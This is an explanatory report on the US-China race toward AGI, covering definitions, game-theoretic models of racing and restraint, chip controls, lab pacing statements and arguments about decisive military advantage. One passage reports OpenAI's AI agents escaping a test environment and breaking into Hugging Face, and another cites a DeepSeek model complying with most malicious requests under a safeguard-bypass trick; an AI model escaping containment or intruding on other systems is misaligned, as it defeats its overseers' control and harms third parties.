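# Can the United States or China win a race to AGI, and what could government monitoring achieve?

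## AGI, the two countries, and what winning or managing would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Only the United States and China have companies that build models anywhere near it, and both governments treat AI as a contest between nations. The American government calls it a race and intends to win. Many analysts think nobody can win it, or that there are several races with different leaders. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

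### What the terms mean

There is no agreed test for AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of papers commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, let each contributor choose a definition. Most chose similar ones, describing a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. These definitions leave open which tasks count and how reliably the system must do them.

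*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay in Huxiu by the Chinese essayist Hu Zhe, compares four incompatible definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines it by economic value, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic by how much AI speeds up research, and the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns something new. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave the arrival of AGI legal consequences, but the two companies have since replaced that clause with a fixed term.

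This vagueness was evident in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Astra's test results can be used to argue either that it is AGI or that it isn't. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to work out the goal in an unfamiliar environment, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Hu Zhe adds that Astra can complete tasks of about 12 hours on its own with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of 70 minutes with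 an 80% success rate. Whether a country with such a model had reached AGI first could therefore depend on the definition used.

Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, but the US government now also uses the word for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever they had written "AI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traced the order's definition to an existing statute. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. An American official who promises to lead the world in SI may therefore not mean superintelligence in the older sense, which is the one that matters to arguments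 about the race.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to build and run models, and developers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. One answer takes little compute, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies of a model doing programming work, takes many chips. A developer short of chips may be able to train a good model but not run enough copies of it.

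Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The American government favours such open-weight models. It argued in the policy text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that startups can build on them without depending on a single supplier, and that organisations with sensitive data can use them without sending that data to a supplier. But nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so a company that publishes them also gives them to the rival country.

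The value of reaching AGI first depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Frontier labs already have their models write code and run experiments. If each model shortens the work on its successor, a lead of a few months could widen without further effort by the leader's human staff. This feedback loop could also stall, because experiments need chips as well as ideas and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. People call the strong form of the loop recursive self-improvement. Giella quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of this process if nothing constrained it.

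### Who is competing

Private companies build the most advanced American models, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and others are spending heavily to join them. The government's role is to supply, buy, restrict and monitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, decides which chips can be exported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the same department, evaluates models, including Chinese ones, and the action plan that AGORA reproduces directs the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. At home the administration prefers agreements to rules. The vice president praised that approach when the administration announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An order that Trump signed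 in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

China's best-known labs are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, the technology company Alibaba, and the startup Moonshot. They too are companies with investors and customers, and they have released many of their strongest models with open weights. Above them stands the party-state: the Communist Party's Central Committee sets the direction, the State Council (the cabinet) issues the plans, and regulators require a security assessment before many AI services reach the public. It would be a mistake to picture the labs as government departments. The State Council's own AI plan of 2017 has "Market-Dominant" among its principles and leaves companies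 the main say over their technical route. The same plan, however, calls for civilian and military research to flow in both directions. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, see in this a structural advantage for China in turning commercial technology into military capability. (Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden; Jim Mitre works at RAND.)

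American and Chinese labs both depend on a supply chain with very few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China under American pressure. Huawei is Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, but its Ascend chips come largely from Chinese factories with older equipment, which limits their quality and number. Because so few companies are involved, a handful of governments can decide who gets the best chips. This is the main reason arguments about slowing or monitoring AI so often become arguments about hardware.

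### How the contest became an official race

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which it described as a new focus of international competition. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China would keep pace with the world's advanced levels by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The 2030 targets cover research, applications and industry, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, but they do not include AGI. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in areas including high-end chips and core algorithms.

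The United States restricted chip sales to China five years later. Its policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that it must instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) connected his remark with the export rules that followed on 7 October. The rules covered advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. They also applied to some products that foreign companies make outside the United States, so they bound firms in Taiwan and elsewhere. Officials gave military modernisation and surveillance as reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and one of them cited China's official goal of leading in AI by 2030.

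In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek said R1 had cost far less to build. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Some observers concluded that the chip controls had failed. Others replied that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that the first version of the controls allowed.

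Six months later, in July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opened by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) reported that the plan listed more than 90 federal actions and compared the task with the space race. The comparison is awkward because no event in AI would show that a country had won as plainly as the Moon landing did.

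### Four ways to win and three ways to manage

In the simplest sense, the winner is whoever builds AGI first, which is what most talk of a race refers to. Kahl and Mitre treated this as one of five races between the two countries. They gave the United States a narrow lead of months in the race to AGI, but judged the American position more precarious in the others, such as adopting AI in the military and the economy.

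Sullivan's phrase points to a different goal, a lasting lead. This contest has no end point, so the leader has to stay ahead every year. A country could reach AGI first and lose its lead within months if the other side copied the method, or it could reach AGI second and pull ahead later with more chips.

Winning in a much stronger sense would mean gaining a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other side can no longer resist or catch up. Against a nuclear power, this would presumably require the ability to destroy or block its weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could provide that ability, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks, while the attacker can never hold a real rehearsal. If Fearon is right, a country might win in both of the earlier senses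 and still be unable to coerce its rival.

Many officials define winning in more commercial terms, as wider adoption. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that if 80 percent of the world uses American technology, "that's winning". The White House similarly predicts in its online *AI Action Plan* that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. This contest is about sales, standards and electricity supply as much as research, and a slightly weaker model that costs much less may do well in it.

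"Managing" the race is also ambiguous. It can mean preventing accidents and war while both sides keep competing. Kahl and Mitre have this in mind when they propose that Washington and Beijing share information about AI incidents and safety practices, much as the United States and the Soviet Union took steps to make their nuclear competition less dangerous. Such measures would not limit what either country builds.

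Managing the race can also mean slowing both sides down, which can conflict with preventing war. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues that speed is itself the danger because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite. She thinks the risky time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when each government must guess what the other has, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Brundage bases his case on corner-cutting he can already point to among companies. Kreps's argument requires the race to be transparent as well as fast, but rivals in a hurry have strong reasons to hide their work.

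The most demanding kind of management is a binding limit, such as a cap on training compute, with a way to check that both sides comply. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, explain that this is hard because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors checking one would have to look deep into the secrets of the other. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware, rather than try to limit AI itself.

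Suppose an American lab builds the first AGI, a Chinese lab follows eight months later, and five years on most of the world's factories and ministries run on cheap Chinese models. One observer says the United States won because it got there first. Another applies Sacks's test and says China won. They agree on every event but mean different things by "winning". They could also disagree about whether the race is manageable if one were thinking of a hotline for accidents and the other of a treaty that caps chips.

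Even people who agree on what the terms mean fall roughly into four camps. One holds that competition makes AGI unstoppable, because neither country will stop while the other might continue. Another holds that one side can win and should try to. A third thinks victory is out of reach or too dangerous to pursue, so the two countries can only manage the race. The last denies that there is a single race. The camps disagree on five points. The first is whether a lead lasts. The second is what monitoring (any gathering of information about AI development by a government) can detect, and the third is whether a country that accepts monitoring loses relative position (its compute or capability compared with its rival's). The fourth is how limits worked in earlier technology races. The fifth is whether Washington and Beijing, which held talks on AI in 2026, would agree to limits and keep them.

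## The argument that competition makes AGI unstoppable

People who think nobody can stop AGI need not think it is safe, or even a good idea. Many of them are frightened of it. Their case is about incentives, and it has three premises:

1. Whoever builds AGI first gains enormously, and whoever comes second loses a lot.
2. No authority above the United States and China can make them keep an agreement.
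3. Neither government can see whether the other is really holding back.

Each government therefore supposedly does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, even if both would prefer that nobody did.

The bleakest version of this argument appears in an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. According to the essay, Washington and Beijing are stuck in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Because a catastrophe would harm everyone but only the winner would keep the prize, "the rational move is to ignore the risk". That conclusion depends on further assumptions about how large the risk is and what each side expects of the other. Game theory is useful here mainly because using it requires stating those assumptions explicitly.

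### The security dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, which leaves the first state no safer than before. This can happen even if none of them wants war. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst where attacking is easier than defending and where nobody can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart because civilian and military systems often work identically, as Vaynman and Volpe point out. It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker, since Fearon doubts that even AGI could disarm a nuclear power.

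The security dilemma explains how two countries can get into a race without either being aggressive. Whether they could get out depends on what each would do if it trusted the other, and the two best-known games in the field imply opposite answers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs. So both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Trust doesn't help, because a suspect who is certain his partner will keep quiet still does better by informing.

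The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter will stay unless he thinks the other will leave. The only obstacle is a lack of trust, so anything that makes each hunter surer that the other will stay can solve the problem.

Journalists and lab employees usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the American labs as facing one because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits the stag hunt. Which game it is depends on what a lab or government would do if it knew that the other side had stopped.

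### A worked example

Suppose each of two governments values winning the race at 100, its rival winning at 20, and both holding back at 60. Any race, even one with only one country in it, has a probability *d* of ending in a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a disaster each can expect 60, the average of 100 and 20.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
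|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 20(1 − *d*) |
| Race | 100(1 − *d*) | 60(1 − *d*) |

When *d* = 0.2, a government whose rival holds back gets 80 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 48 by racing and 16 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so in this prisoner's dilemma both governments race and get 48 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

At *d* = 0.5, racing alone is worth only 50, less than the 60 from joint restraint, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. If its rival races, it should still race, because racing is then worth 30 and holding back only 10. The switch to this kind of game, called a stag hunt, comes at *d* = 0.4, where racing alone is worth exactly 60.

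Above that point, the decision depends on how likely each government thinks the other is to hold back. With these values, restraint is the better choice if that probability exceeds 2(1 − *d*)/3*d*. This threshold falls as the race becomes more dangerous, from 0.67 at *d* = 0.5 to 0.44 at *d* = 0.6.

The Lowy essay's conclusion is half right. If a government is sure its rival will race, it should race too, however high the risk, because 60(1 − *d*) is always three times 20(1 − *d*). But if it thinks its rival would stop and puts the chance of disaster at one half, it loses by ignoring the risk.

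Nobody has measured any of these values, and some of the assumptions matter more than others.

The payoff for joint restraint matters a great deal. If holding back still allowed most of the medical and economic benefits of AI, and was worth 80 instead of 60, the stag hunt would begin at *d* = 0.2. If it was worth only 30, both governments would prefer an open race at any risk below one half, so there would be no dilemma. Hostility matters less than one might expect. If a rival's victory was worth nothing, the trust needed at *d* = 0.5 would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71.

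The example also assumes the same risk of disaster whether one country races or both do, although a country with no competitor could take its time. If the risk is 0.1 when one country races and 0.8 when both do, a country whose rival races gets 18 by holding back and only 12 by racing. Even the rule that a country must race if its rival does then fails, and the game becomes chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way.

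This reasoning also assumes that both governments agree on *d*. If one puts it at 0.5 and the other at 0.1, the more confident government races whatever the other does, and the worried one, knowing this, has to race too. This is probably the best reason to take seriously the pessimists' argument that competition makes AGI unstoppable, even if AGI is very dangerous.

Finally, each government in the game moves once, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose instead that a government could detect cheating and join the race before losing any ground. The cheater would then get 60(1 − *d*), which is less than the 60 from joint restraint at any risk above zero, so joint restraint could hold even where the one-move game is a prisoner's dilemma. Detection needn't be certain, since at *d* = 0.2 cheating has a lower expected payoff than restraint once the chance of timely detection is above 0.625.

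### How much safety racers give up

Real developers also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

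A team values its own successful AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

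| Teams, enmity and *µ* | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity, more emphasis on skill and fewer teams make the race safer. Surprisingly, knowing each other's capabilities makes it more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows, so with a small lead it has to cut corners or lose. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. However, public knowledge can be safer than private when enmity and the emphasis on skill (*µ*) are both low.

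Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected that the competitor with the best score shouldn't always win, because research involves luck. They modelled a race between two states and added a decisiveness parameter, *m*, which sets how much a small lead improves the odds. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10, and nearly always at *m* = 50.

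This changes the result about knowledge. Public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when the race is highly decisive. In one simulation with high enmity, the two are equally dangerous at *m* = 6. Below that, public capabilities are safer because a state that can see it is far behind tends to stop taking risks, which outweighs the extra danger from close races. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

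They illustrate this with Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in public in October 1957. The United States, a close second, sped up its own programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they aren't much of a test because the authors chose them to fit the model's categories. The authors also concede that the space race was probably less risky than many others.

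Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one and its builders know what additional effort will achieve. Frontier AI labs now seem closer to that situation than to that of the physicists of 1939, who didn't know how much uranium a bomb would need. If so, close rivals that can see each other's test scores may meet the model's conditions for a dangerous race.

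Neither model can show that the race is unstoppable, because both assume that every country in it has already entered. Emery-Xu and his co-authors say that a fuller version should let states stay out, and note that most countries have never started a nuclear weapons programme. In *The IAEA Solution*, a related model by Stafford and Trager (2022), the country that is behind can agree not to pursue one technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. This pact is self-enforcing, so no world authority is necessary. When the rewards for being first are high, however, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries.

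The finding about knowledge concerns what states learn about their rivals' capabilities. In these models states don't learn whether a rival is keeping a promise, because nobody has made one, so the finding is not an argument against monitoring. A lab may well hurry if it learns that a competitor is two months behind, but it could slow down if it learns that the competitor has halted its training run. Monitoring meant to confirm a halt could therefore do some harm as well as good if it also reveals how capable the rival is.

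### What the labs did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading American labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

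The list of signatories grew to 1,386 and includes Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count from the first day, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

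The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They also disagree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

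The statement is weaker evidence about the race than it seems. Signing it requires little of anyone, and someone in a prisoner's dilemma has as much reason to call for joint restraint as someone in a stag hunt. It does show that many people who build these systems think the obstacle to restraint is a lack of coordination, and few of them seem to think that progress would continue whatever anyone did.

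Actual delays are better evidence. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The government also held labs back. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model. The government can therefore impose restraint on all American companies. But in these cases it restricted access to finished models, which is easier than limiting research.

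Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the aim was mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

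In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks a leader has room to slow down somewhat. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and Chinese models rarely trail them by more than a year. This largely matches Armstrong's model, in which a leader gives up part of its lead for safety.

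Anthropic's delay may have set it back very little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with their existing models while the new one waits. Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day rule, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. The model is very uncertain, but the reasoning behind these figures is fairly simple.

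Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to test the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared that essay's proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

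Anthropic's delay therefore refutes only the crudest form of the argument, that no competitor will ever slow down. Accepting a delay of a few days doesn't show that a company would give up its lead. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower. If people who follow the company closely can't tell, Chinese officials presumably can't either.

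### The premise that carries the argument

Large gains for the winner make cheating tempting, but governments can still hold back. In the worked example, two governments that trust each other do so at *d* = 0.5, even though the prize is still 100. Governments can also hold back without a world authority. States have no such authority over them in any field, yet they have declined to build some weapons that they could have built.

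The argument depends most on the premise that neither side can see whether the other is holding back. If each could detect a breach and respond in time, the prisoner's dilemma would be much closer to a stag hunt. Otherwise, even two frightened governments may race because neither can rule out that the other is already racing. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. That could work if Beijing's main worry is that Washington won't stop, but the pause wouldn't sway Beijing if it would race even against a rival it knew had stopped.

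How early and how reliably monitoring has to detect AGI work depends on how quickly a head start grows and how long it lasts. If AI research speeds itself up, a few months of undetected work might produce a lead that the other country can't close, and discovering the work afterwards would not help. If progress is slower, or if the country behind can copy what the leader has done, a government can tolerate late and imperfect warning.

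## The view that the race can be won

People who think the race can be won expect a head start to grow quickly. They usually agree that neither side will stop, and conclude that the United States should reach AGI first by as wide a margin as possible. This idea has influenced policy for years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip sales partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

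### Aschenbrenner's case

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case that the race can be won. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

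Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was no bigger, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very rapidly.

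He didn't assume that America would win. China could already make fairly advanced chips, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought security at the American labs was so poor that China could steal their methods, or even the finished weights.

A long lead would matter for safety too. A country two years ahead could, for example, pause for six months at a dangerous moment to make sure it could control its systems and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking out of it.

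Yet his plan ends with the United States offering China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. In return, America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he thinks ultimately rests on American military power.

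One of his footnotes suggests why he might trust this agreement more than an earlier one. He writes that arms control is stable when cheating can't change who is stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads each after the arms control of the 1980s, so a crash programme to build more would have gained little. Between close rivals in AI, a few months of secret work might decide the race. A country already far behind would gain much less by cheating, provided the leader noticed before the other country caught up, so the deal would still need monitoring.

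It would also need a good deal of political cooperation, which Aschenbrenner has been worst at forecasting. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his predictions, rates him as more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The most detailed recent version of this view comes from Anthropic, a company in the race. *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible states of the rivalry in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to have transformative effects.

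In the scenario Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its chip controls, made American models much harder to distill, and adopted AI quickly. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing, so a capability that appears in America in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese firms sell mainly to a small group of autocracies.

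In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese labs train on American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad, and their models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than America does in its economy and armed forces, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough systems in poorer countries. The balance of power shifts towards China, even though American models are still slightly better. America could therefore reach AGI first and still lose the wider competition with China.

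This is why Anthropic dislikes the word "race", which it thinks wrongly implies a finish line. Anthropic describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes its economy. It considers capability the most important.

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so the policies it recommends would also protect its own business. That is a reason to look closely at the parts of the argument that the company mostly asserts, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

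Anthropic argues that talks with China about AI safety have the best prospects when America is far ahead. If the two countries were nearly level, companies in both would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. A large lead, it says, would ease that pressure and give America leverage over China.

The point about pressure fits Armstrong's model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. But it concerns the leader's own caution, whereas talks need two willing governments, and a comfortable leader may see little reason to have them. In September 2026, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would rather not work with China on AI because America was so far ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*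 (2026). This is one remark by one president, so it doesn't settle whether a lead generally makes cooperation less likely.

Anthropic also points to poor safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about those labs leading the frontier, but they don't show that the labs would become more careful if they fell further behind.

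### What Trump wants from the lead

Trump's version of this view is much simpler. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters in Ireland asked the president whether he agreed. He said America was leading and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help address the risks. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

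That weekend he told a Fox News correspondent that America was "about a year, maybe a year and a half" ahead of China and that nobody was in third place, according to LaPresse's *AI, Trump dines with Anthropic CEO* (2026). His estimate is within the six to 18 months that the China analyst Matt Sheehan had given in PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*, though other estimates were shorter.

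Trump, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all want America well ahead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would give up some of that lead for safety, and Amodei has begun to do so on a small scale with Anthropic's six-week delay. Trump wants to keep all of it, and in these remarks he did not explain how winning would make AI safer or what America would do after winning.

### How a lead would become a victory

The full argument is that a lead in chips gives a country a lead in research, which brings it better weapons and more wealth, and that these let it set terms the other side has to accept.

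The case for winning starts with chips, because a country with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more. Once AI does much of the research, more compute also means more researchers. Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor that could be controlled. He wanted America to keep as large a lead as possible.

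The lead can widen in this way only if discoveries stay with the country that makes them, and they often don't. Aschenbrenner thought someone could explain the essential recipe for a model in a one-hour call, and Anthropic believes Chinese labs have kept up partly through distillation. If Chinese labs can keep doing this, faster American research will also speed up theirs. The strategy therefore requires much better security at the labs as well as more chips.

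The military step depends on how much AI speeds up weapons development. If AI produced a century of progress in ten years, a tenfold speed-up, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War. Trump's lead of a year to 18 months would equal 10 to 15 years. If AI made weapons research only three times as fast, Trump's lead would amount to three to four and a half years, which is hardly decisive when armies routinely use equipment decades old. If progress later slowed, a rival on the same path would reach the same point a year or so after the leader.

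A country that leads in AI also has to build the weapons. Anthropic expects new capabilities in hacking, targeting and the control of drone swarms to be deployed within weeks. That is plausible for software, but drones, missile interceptors and sensors for finding submarines have to be made in factories. Chhabra told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence base was more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. He worried that China might be far better placed to exploit powerful AI. Even if an American lead in AI produced better designs, China could therefore build more weapons, at least until America had rebuilt its industry.

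The Gulf War comparison also leaves out nuclear weapons, which Iraq didn't have. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome those too. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites a recent Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies stopped, as an example of what superior missile defence can do. But 1% of 300 is still three missiles, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. The attacker would have to do far better than Israel did and be confident of it in advance, and Fearon doubts anyone could be that confident.

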